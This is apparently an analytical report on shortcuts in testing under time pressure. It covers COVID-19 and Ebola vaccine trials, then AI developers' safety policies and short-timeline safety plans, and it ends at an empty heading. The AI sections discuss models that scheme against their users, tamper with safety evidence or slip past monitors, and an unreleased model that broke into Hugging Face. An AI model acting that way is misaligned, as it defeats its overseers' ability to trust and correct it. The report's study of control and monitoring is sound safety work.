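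Many of the later time savings came from overlapping steps. The first volunteers received Moderna's vaccine before researchers had finished testing whether it protected animals. Pfizer merged phases 2 and 3 into one trial. Companies refined their manufacturing while the trials ran, and governments helped pay for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The added risk was largely financial, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme, missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, but Americans outside the trials got their first injections three days after the first authorisation.

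Some of the money was wasted. The European Union ordered 225 million doses of a vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used mRNA, as Moderna's and Pfizer's did. The vaccine prevented only 48% of cases in its large trial, partly because new variants were spreading, and CureVac abandoned it in October 2021. Skipping that trial because the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines used the same technology would have meant giving people a much weaker vaccine.

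Regulators cut waiting time by reviewing data as they arrived, a practice called rolling review that the FDA already used for cancer drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Lessons Learnt on Building a Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls* explains that European regulators also reviewed manufacturing data this way, so that the production paperwork would be ready when the trial results came in.

| What people did | Way of saving time | What it cost |
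|---|---|---|
| Used earlier research on SARS and MERS | None of the five, since the work came first | Nothing |
| Ran animal studies, trial phases and factory work together | Overlap | Some extra risk to early volunteers, and money spent on failed vaccines |
| Reviewed data as they arrived | Cut waiting time | Nothing, if reviewers read as carefully |
| Ran very large trials that ended on a count of cases | Cut waiting time | Money, and a shorter view of each volunteer |
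| Released vaccines after two months' follow-up | Shrink the test and postpone the rest | Early knowledge of how long protection lasts |

### Why the trials could end in months

The length of a vaccine trial depends mainly on how long it takes for enough volunteers to fall ill. Pfizer enrolled about 43,500 people, gave half of them a placebo, and planned its final analysis for when 164 had caught COVID-19. The analysis included 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were almost equal in size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162), with a plausible range of 90% to 98%. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and counted 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group.

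A trial of 3,000 people, the top of the FDA's usual range for phase 3, would have needed more than 14 times as long to collect as many cases at the same rate of infection. The autumn wave also helped, because the fast spread that makes a vaccine more urgent also lets researchers test it more quickly. This weakens the claim that a proper trial cannot finish in an emergency, at least for a common infection.

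### Two months instead of six

In October 2020 the FDA told companies that before it would authorize a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use, it expected at least half the trial volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the agency also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group. It wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people too, according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

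The two leading trials began at the end of July, so only their earliest volunteers could complete the follow-up by the end of October (Medical Xpress (2020)). That made a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. President Trump called the rule "just another political hit job", Roll Call reported.

Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior officials in the FDA's vaccine office, defended two months of follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They explained that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to detect and assess them. It would also show whether protection disappeared as soon as the initial antibody response faded. They acknowledged that the new technologies were an argument for waiting longer. For full approval, the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data,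 and researchers had followed volunteers in one trial of the shingles vaccine Shingrix for a median of 3.9 years.

The rule caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on the 20th, once it had the safety data. Without the rule it might have applied a few weeks earlier, because it had dropped a plan to look at the results after 32 cases, and there were 94 by the time it looked. More than a thousand Americans were dying each day, so even an eleven-day delay mattered. But the first doses would have reached few people, and protection takes weeks to build.

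### What nobody knew in December 2020

The two-month rule left several questions unanswered. The table shows how people answered them and whether a six-month rule would have given the FDA the answers.

| Question | How people found out | Would six months have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| How long does protection last? | Pfizer kept following its volunteers | Partly |
| Does the vaccine reduce transmission? | Researchers studied infections within households | No |
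| Does it cause rare clots? | Doctors reported unusual cases | No |
| Does it cause heart inflammation? | Health authorities followed up cases in young men | No |

The vaccine's efficacy fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. Knowing this sooner would have helped regulators plan boosters, but it would hardly have changed the decision to authorise, since the FDA required only 50% efficacy. No trial in 2020 could have measured protection against the Delta and Omicron variants, which became widespread only later.

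A longer trial would not have shown whether the vaccines reduced transmission either, because the main trials counted people who felt ill and then tested positive. People without symptoms could still pass on the virus. To measure transmission, researchers needed to swab volunteers regularly or test the people they lived with. In 2021, English researchers used health records to study household spread and found that infected people were 40% to 50% less likely to infect others at home if they had been vaccinated.

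The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines caused rare but dangerous blood clots. In March 2021 Norwegian doctors saw five cases among about 130,000 people given the AstraZeneca vaccine. The American rate for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was lower, at roughly 4 per million doses. At that rate, by the rule of three, researchers would have had to vaccinate 750,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Johnson & Johnson vaccinated about 22,000 people in its main trial. One of them did develop such a clot, but a single case couldn't show whether the vaccine was responsible. The company paused the trial, found no clear cause and resumed.

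The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines can cause heart inflammation, usually mild and mostly in young men. Israeli researchers estimated the risk after the second Pfizer dose at about 1 in 6,600 for males aged 16 to 19. A trial would have needed to vaccinate almost 20,000 males of that age to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Pfizer's trial vaccinated about that many people across all ages.

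Heart inflammation usually starts within a week of the injection and the clots within about a month. Both therefore fell within the two months of follow-up, but the trials had too few volunteers for researchers to detect these side effects or interpret the cases they saw. Monitoring after release detected the clots quickly. US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six reported cases in nearly 7 million doses, and several European countries restricted AstraZeneca's to older people, whose risk from COVID-19 was much higher.

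### Giving the vaccine to the control group

Krause and Gruber asked companies to keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible, and argued that an emergency use authorization was not in itself a reason to vaccinate everyone in them. In early 2021, Pfizer and Moderna nevertheless told volunteers what they had received and offered the vaccine to those on placebo. Most of those volunteers took it within months.

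It is hard to blame the companies for offering the vaccine to volunteers who had received a placebo. Those volunteers had taken a risk for everyone else, and many were health workers or older people who would have left the trial because they could soon get a vaccine elsewhere. But researchers then had to compare people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not, and those groups differ in health, age and caution. As with accelerated approval, the test was harder to finish once the product was available.

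Some statisticians proposed a better compromise. In a second round of injections, the placebo group would get the vaccine and the vaccine group would get a placebo, without anyone learning who had received which first. This would protect all the volunteers and still let researchers measure how protection faded, by comparing people vaccinated early with those vaccinated later. Moderna did something similar, but told volunteers which injections they had received. In July and August 2021, the volunteers vaccinated later had 36% fewer infections than those vaccinated in the first round, which was useful evidence that protection faded. Researchers could not tell from this comparison how either group would have fared without the vaccine.

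### Sputnik V: approved before its large trial

Russia registered its vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, after its developers had tried it on 76 volunteers with no control group. The large trial began only the following month, and *The Lancet* published interim results in February 2021. Of the 14,964 people who got the vaccine, 16 fell ill, compared with 62 of the 4,902 who got a placebo, an efficacy of about 92%.

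Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers and asked to see the underlying data. The developers blamed typing errors. The European Medicines Agency and the WHO never approved the vaccine, although later studies of people vaccinated in Hungary and Argentina suggested that it protected them well.

Russia's vaccine seems to have worked, but Russia could not have known that from testing it on 76 people, and approving CureVac's vaccine on similar evidence would have gone badly. Russia also gained little time. Mass vaccination started in Moscow on 5 December, three days before Britain began giving people a vaccine that had completed a large trial. The August approval did little to speed up vaccination because very few doses were available for months.

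In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine. The early approval doesn't fully explain this, because Russians had other reasons to distrust the authorities, but it did give people a reasonable argument for doubting the vaccine.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed a faster way to measure efficacy. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give others a placebo and then expose them all to the virus. They don't have to wait for people to catch it in ordinary life, so they need far fewer volunteers. A trial with 50 people in each group could give a clear result. If half the placebo group became infected and the vaccine was 90% effective, there would be about 25 infections in the placebo group and two or three in the vaccinated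 group.

Tens of thousands of people volunteered through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. Supporters compared the risk of death for healthy young adults with the risk of donating a kidney, which doctors allow. The volunteers would be accepting danger for the sake of others, and every week saved might prevent thousands of deaths.

Jeffrey Kahn and colleagues argued in late 2020 that COVID-19 challenge trials were unethical for the time being. Doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Results in people in their twenties might not apply to people in their eighties, who needed the vaccine most. Kahn and his colleagues also doubted that a challenge trial would save time, since researchers first had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose.

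The critics were largely right about timing. Researchers in London infected the first volunteer in March 2021, when tens of millions of people had already been vaccinated. They gave the virus to 36 people aged 18 to 29 to find a workable dose, and 18 of the 34 they analysed became infected. None became seriously ill. Researchers might have been able to start earlier, but a trial of 100 people is too small to reveal much about side effects. Regulators would still have wanted thousands of volunteers followed for two months, and the ordinary trials in 2020 measured efficacy in about that time anyway.

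Challenge trials would have been more useful if the virus had been spreading slowly, as it was in some countries in the summer of 2020. They could also have helped researchers pick the best of many candidate vaccines, or shown whether vaccinated people still shed virus, which the large trials did not establish.

### How many lives did the speed save?

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the reported deaths in 185 countries and ran it again without vaccines. When they used excess deaths, which include deaths that doctors never attributed to COVID-19, their estimate was 19.8 million.

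John Ioannidis and colleagues reached a much lower number in 2025. They multiplied estimates of how many people were infected, how deadly infection was at each age and how well the vaccines worked. They calculated that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths by late 2024 (range 1.4 to 4 million), about 1.1 million of them before Omicron. The two groups differ mainly in how many people they think would have died without vaccines, which nobody can observe.

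Both figures measure the benefit of having vaccines at all, not of shortening the follow-up. Suppose the FDA and other regulators had required six months of follow-up instead of two, and vaccination had begun four months later. If the first year's benefit was spread evenly, the delay would have led to about 4.8 million more deaths by Watson's lower figure and about 370,000 by Ioannidis's. This estimate is crude, because factories could have stockpiled doses during the wait. Even so, the loss of life would have been enormous compared with what people would have learned, which was mainly that protection declines somewhat.

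Using another Imperial model, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 8.3 million fewer people would have died if vaccination had begun only 100 days after scientists published the virus's sequence. Governments and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, have adopted 100 days as a goal for future pandemics. But two doses four weeks apart, followed by two months of observation, alone take almost 90 days. Developers could meet the goal only if they relied heavily on data from earlier vaccines of the same type, or if regulators accepted a shorter test.

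### Stricter American rules after the emergency

Regulators allowed companies to update their COVID-19 vaccines for new variants without another large trial, accepting immune responses as a surrogate for efficacy. Moderna's Omicron update took nine weeks from new strain to approval, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026).

In May 2025 Makary and the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, Prasad, announced that this would continue for people over 64 and others at high risk. For healthy younger people, companies would need to run a placebo-controlled trial that counted cases of illness. By then most Americans had been vaccinated, infected or both, so a healthy 30-year-old had much less to gain from another dose than in 2020, which is a fair reason to ask for better evidence. In practice, though, a variant may have disappeared by the time researchers finish testing a vaccine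 against it.

In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Earlier investments of the same kind paid for the research and factories that let Moderna start its first trial in 63 days.

### Testing an Ebola vaccine in rings

Ebola vaccines are harder to test than COVID-19 vaccines because Ebola outbreaks are usually small and scattered. Researchers could vaccinate 40,000 randomly chosen people and never see a case. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, Canadian scientists had a vaccine that had protected monkeys almost ten years earlier, but nobody had yet run a clinical trial of it. According to CHOP, there had been little urgency to develop an Ebola vaccine because outbreaks were so rare.

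In March 2015 the WHO, the Guinean government and their partners began testing an Ebola vaccine in Guinea. Whenever doctors confirmed a case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, who together formed a "ring". The team randomly assigned each ring to be offered the vaccine either at once or 21 days later. The rings that waited served as the control group, and the team eventually offered the vaccine to everyone eligible.

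The researchers counted cases from the tenth day onwards, because people who fell ill earlier had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. They found no cases among people vaccinated at once and 16 in the rings that waited. In July, after the first results, the organisers began vaccinating every new ring immediately.

The main reported efficacy was 100%, with a lower bound of about 70%. An expert committee of the US National Academies thought the vaccine probably gave some protection, possibly a lot, but said that a comparison of everyone in the rings, including people who were never vaccinated, could not rule out that it had no effect. The vaccine, now called Ervebo, has since helped contain several outbreaks of the Zaire species of the virus.

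Two other West African trials, which did not use the ring design, show its advantage. Researchers in Liberia planned to enrol about 28,000 people but stopped at 1,500 because the epidemic was ending. A trial of about 8,000 health workers and others in Sierra Leone had too few cases to measure efficacy.

### Four days in Uganda

Ervebo is not known to protect against the Sudan species of Ebola, which caused an outbreak in Uganda in September 2022. Candidate vaccines existed, but the first doses for a trial arrived in December, 79 days after officials declared the outbreak. By then the last patient had gone home, and there was nobody left to vaccinate.

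The organisers continued to prepare by storing doses in Uganda, training teams and agreeing on a protocol for a ring trial. Researchers also planned a separate safety trial between outbreaks, with a "living protocol" that they could reuse for new vaccines, according to the registry entry copied by Syfrah. Uganda declared another outbreak of the Sudan virus on 30 January 2025, and the ring trial vaccinated its first volunteers four days later. The preparation shortened only the waiting time, and the trial kept its random assignment.

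The outbreak ended in April after 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine works. Other control measures probably did the most to contain it. Researchers may need to combine data from several small outbreaks to find out whether the vaccine works, and they can do that only if they use the same protocol each time.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of another species, Bundibugyo virus. The virus had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so developers had concentrated on the Zaire species, and there was no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo. By 30 November there were more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

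PARTNERS, a randomised trial of two treatments, enrolled its first patient on 2 July, 48 days after the declaration. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) explains that researchers had settled the core protocol at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024 and only had to add and approve sections for this virus and the countries involved. Patients receive one drug, the other, both or neither, so the trial can test the drugs separately and together. The vaccine trial, Tumaini, began on 23 October, 161 days after the declaration. By then 4,687 people had died, according to Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026).

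Some of that delay came from doubt about what to test. Ervebo was the only vaccine ready in quantity, but CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus that's driving Congo* reports that three months after a dose, people's antibody response to Bundibugyo was about eight times weaker than to Zaire. WHO advisers declined to prioritise Ervebo in May but changed their minds on 31 July after seeing new data. They recommended going straight to phase 3, which was sensible because hundreds of thousands of people in Africa had already received the vaccine. Clinical Trials Arena reports that they also warned it might not prevent many infections, although it might prevent deaths.

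After that recommendation, another 84 days passed before the first injection. Doses had reached the country by 25 August, but according to CEPI, the partners were then still writing the protocol, forming a consortium and planning their applications to regulators. Fighting in the region made the work harder, but the treatment trial was running in the same province. Agreeing on a vaccine protocol in advance could have removed much of this wait without weakening the test.

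Work on the University of Oxford's vaccine, designed specifically for Bundibugyo, moved fast at first. Its manufacturer had made 620,000 doses by the end of July, before anyone knew whether it worked, and the first volunteer in Britain received it on 24 July. The first person in Tumaini received it on 30 November. Regulators needed early safety data before they could offer it to people in Congo, but four months was a long delay when the doses were already made. If the vaccine works, some of the people who died in those months could have been protected in a trial.

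By late August, 160 of Congo's health workers had been infected and 43 had died, according to Health Policy Watch, and officials set aside 50,000 doses of Ervebo for front-line staff, separate from the 20,000 for the trial. The argument from urgency is strong here, since the workers faced a high risk and the vaccine had a good safety record. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) reports that an African expert group advised giving these doses under a study protocol too, to see whether the vaccine made the disease milder. But without a control group, it will be hard to separate the vaccine's effect from that of better protective equipment or earlier treatment. If doses arrived in batches, officials could have drawn lots to decide which hospitals went first, creating a comparison without holding back any vaccine.

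The Tumaini ring trial depends on finding each patient's contacts, and health workers are missing many of them. ABC News' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that more than six months into the outbreak, new cases were still appearing among people nobody had been monitoring. A ring trial can't protect those people or collect data from them until contact tracing improves, however quickly the next vaccine arrives.

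## How are short AI timelines used to argue about testing?

A short AI timeline is a forecast of something nobody has seen yet, such as a system that can do all the work of the best human AI researchers, whereas health officials in an epidemic can count the cases. People who accept the forecast disagree about what it means for testing. Some say that a careful developer shouldn't stop while its rivals carry on. Others would limit safety work to what people can finish in time, or hand much of it to AI. Still others call for compulsory tests or a halt.

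### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) but dropped it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It wrote that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

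Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. The thresholds in the old policy had turned out vaguer than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. Governments had been slow to act on safety. Some of the safeguards that more advanced models would need may be beyond any single company, and the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of protection against theft by state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

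Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any if-then commitment has this weakness if the company that made it also judges the test. Using outside testers would address this more directly than dropping the commitment.

### What replaced the promise

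Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It publishes its goals for future safety work in a roadmap but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which also covers unreleased models used inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

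The company still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
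| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, but it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic's argument is about the fourth situation. In April, Anthropic added the words about considering a pause, calling them mostly a clarification. They remain in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

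Other revisions since February allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request an outside review, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. But the revisions also guarantee the unredacted Risk Report to only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

Anthropic has also revised its definition of "highly capable" twice. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is a serious problem if time is short, because staff may still be debating the definition when such a model is built.

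### The critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the policy change before it needed to use it, but he expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for releasing almost anything.

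The old promise was not absolute, since the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if a rival was careless, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer needs evidence that a rival is dangerous to justify weaker safeguards, and it must strengthen them only if someone shows that its rivals are safe or far behind.

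Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports, but feared that without a fixed threshold that could stop development, there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* complained that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release AI they judged highly dangerous.

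Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, then warmed to it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think the Risk Reports are valuable. But they also point out that people would have taken the danger seriously if a leading company had stopped work, and that a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect.

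### Would it help if one company paused?

Suppose five developers each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 9.6%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 7.8%. Each developer can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain if it stopped alone, but cutting the chance of a catastrophe by nearly two percentage points is still a large benefit.

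Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that the world could be less safe if it paused. In this example, that would require each of the other four developers to become about a quarter more dangerous without Anthropic, raising the risk from each to roughly 2.5%. This is possible. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later added filters like the ones it uses against bioweapons. However, Anthropic had this influence while its promise to pause was in force, so its influence is also an argument for keeping the promise.

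OpenAI has since shown that one company can pause for a short time. In August 2026 it told reporters that it had paused training to prepare models for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI said the new measures were not a direct reaction to the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and that it had committed to do so in its own framework.

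On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A later version of Astra is now among the strongest public models, so the pause did not stop OpenAI from competing. But the pause was only partial, and a company that stopped all development for a year might well fall behind.

Anthropic's argument is about stopping development. Most tests can run while other work continues, so the argument gives a developer little reason to test less.

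### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this. On its own, the statement sounds like permission to copy the least careful company.

The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards against that type of danger only if three conditions hold:

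- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI announces it publicly.
- OpenAI remains more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

The clause lets OpenAI weaken safeguards but not skip tests. To use it, OpenAI would also have to investigate what the rival's model could do and how well the rival had protected it. Anthropic's old exception could apply even if a rival was only about to act.

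The clause still has weaknesses. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the first condition becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second poorly protected model may add little risk. The third condition is also easy to meet. If the rival blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to 60% and still be more protective. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

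### A plan for a company that will wait only three months

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, imagines a company that expects to build AI as capable as its top researchers by 2027. The company will follow his safety plan but won't accept more than three months' delay. He thinks this timeline is the most likely one, but asks sceptical readers only to agree that it has more than a 10% chance.

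He assumes that safety researchers will make no major breakthrough and that governments will do little. Under those conditions, he wants at least two things. Nobody should be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. And if the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is "scheming", or secretly working against its users, they must be able to detect or stop it.

His list of essentials follows from these aims. Developers should keep models whose written reasoning people can read and trust, even if that makes them twice as expensive to run, or five times for high-stakes work. They should monitor both the reasoning and the actions of their models, and develop "control" methods for using a model safely even if it is scheming. The other essentials are research on how scheming arises, strong evaluations and better security.

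Hobbhahn gives lower priority to basic research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model. He wants it to continue, but thinks relying on it would be too risky with so little time. He also gives up on some goals altogether. He doubts that companies could put in place every recommended defence against the most capable state hackers within two or three years, or develop the kind of safety culture he would like, which he compares to a military's.

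He keeps evaluations in the essential layer and expects designing them to take at least as much work as inventing the safety methods they check. He also objects to companies building the most capable model they can before starting on safety. He thinks they should test versions of the model during training, so that safety work overlaps with development and need not delay the release.

Hobbhahn openly acknowledges the plan's weaknesses, calling it a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach. He says a better version would state where the danger comes from, how much risk the company accepts and what it will spend on safety, and would have strong evidence that the different protections do not fail in the same situations. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad behaviour. Together they miss only 1 case in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they all miss the same cases,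 which is no better than using one monitor. A developer can find out which is true only by testing the monitors together.

He also notes an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning. A reader commented on the essay that Hobbhahn's plan leaves out most of what might get governments involved, such as demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials and preparing for emergencies. The three-month limit is an assumption about what a company will tolerate, so the plan can't show that three months is enough. Hobbhahn says he would prefer the world to be better prepared.

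### Asking AI to do the safety research

Hobbhahn's plan relies on AI to do the safety research that humans would not have time to do. In his main scenario, the first sufficiently capable model does a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. The company then uses that research to make the next model safe. In his model of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom similarly assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have a capable system to study.

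This hope is reasonable because AI could run many experiments at once and might have ideas that people have missed. But the company would be trusting a model to help decide whether models are trustworthy. Anthropic warns that AI may soon produce much of the analysis behind its safety assessments and may also be good at deception. Reviewers should then hold that analysis to very high standards and consider whether an AI has tampered with the evidence. A model with wide access inside a company could also influence how its successor is trained.

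If an AI designs a monitor, people can try it on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, without telling the AI which ones they are. Testers exposed bad antibody tests in a similar way with the National Cancer Institute's panel of blood samples, because they already knew the right answers. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its important development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to attack its own auditing methods to see whether they hold up. Researchers can also use control methods, in which a "red team" plays the part of a scheming model and tries to get past the safeguards.

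Claims about models that nobody has built yet are harder to check. An AI might argue convincingly that a new training method will keep working in much more capable systems, but today's experiments may not show whether that is true.

Human checking limits how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose a safety project needs ten months of research and two months of human checking. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast, the project still takes 2.1 months, which is less than six times as fast as before. Nearly all of that time is checking, so a company in a hurry would save the most time by cutting the step that protects it from a mistaken or dishonest result. It would be safer to hire more checkers, or to start with research whose results people can verify quickly.

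### The same forecast as a reason to test more

A short timeline can also be an argument for stricter testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this case with some hesitation in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025). Until then, he had recommended "no regret" policies, which are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. They include building up independent organisations to evaluate AI, better monitoring of AI's effect on the economy, and stronger security at AI companies.

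Clark thought these policies would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems were coming in late 2026 or 2027. One of the stronger options he listed was a law requiring outside experts to test models before release. He warned that this would be "extremely costly" because it would slow development and might provoke a backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law. If the forecast was wrong, people might regret the policy.

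The backlash is a fair concern, since a failed mandate could make a later one harder to pass. But a government can loosen an unnecessary testing rule more readily than it can recover from a catastrophe that a test would have prevented, which it can't reverse. The independent testers would be useful on any timeline, so a government could build them up now and decide later whether to make their tests compulsory.

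A law would also deal with the problem of pausing alone. If every developer must pass the same test, a careful company loses no ground to a careless one, at least in countries that enforce the law. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have outside bodies judge every leading developer's safety case. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong rules than it has.

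Some people go further and want a halt. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building larger models and focus on advocating a pause, though not because of its old promise. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the excuse that politicians have no interest in one. McInnis argues that AI companies help create that interest, so their leaders should say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Supporters also value a pause because the case for it doesn't depend on an exact forecast. If people already know they can't make a more powerful system safe, it matters less whether that system is two years away or six.

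The researcher known as davidad draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that in 2026 racing gives most people now alive the best chance of a good outcome. He thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that this is no longer plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, says the situation might be different if there were strong political support for treating AI like nuclear power, and fears that asking for too much could backfire.

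Much of this disagreement is about politics. Habryka and davidad could agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about a pause, because only one of them thinks governments might be persuaded.

### How good are the forecasts?

Recent experience favours people who expect fast progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

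The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both answers assume that this happens this century, so allowing for the possibility that it doesn't would push the medians later.

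Todd's results suggest that these dates may be too late, especially the superforecasters'. But he scored predictions about the next year or so, such as test results and company revenue. Someone who greatly underestimated a mathematics score could still be right that AI will take decades to outperform people in some profession. The institute's milestone is also much harder to reach than Hobbhahn's, because an AI could match the best AI researchers long before it outperformed the best people in every other office job. The two sets of dates therefore conflict less than they seem to.

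People should plan for a range of dates, which they can do without settling whose forecast is right. A three-month test takes up an eighth of the remaining time if the decisive event is two years away, but only about 1% if it arrives in 2050. Skipping the test therefore saves very little time, relatively, if the event is far off, but if it is close, the three months matter much more and it is worth looking for ways to avoid the delay.

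### Less testing, earlier testing or a halt?

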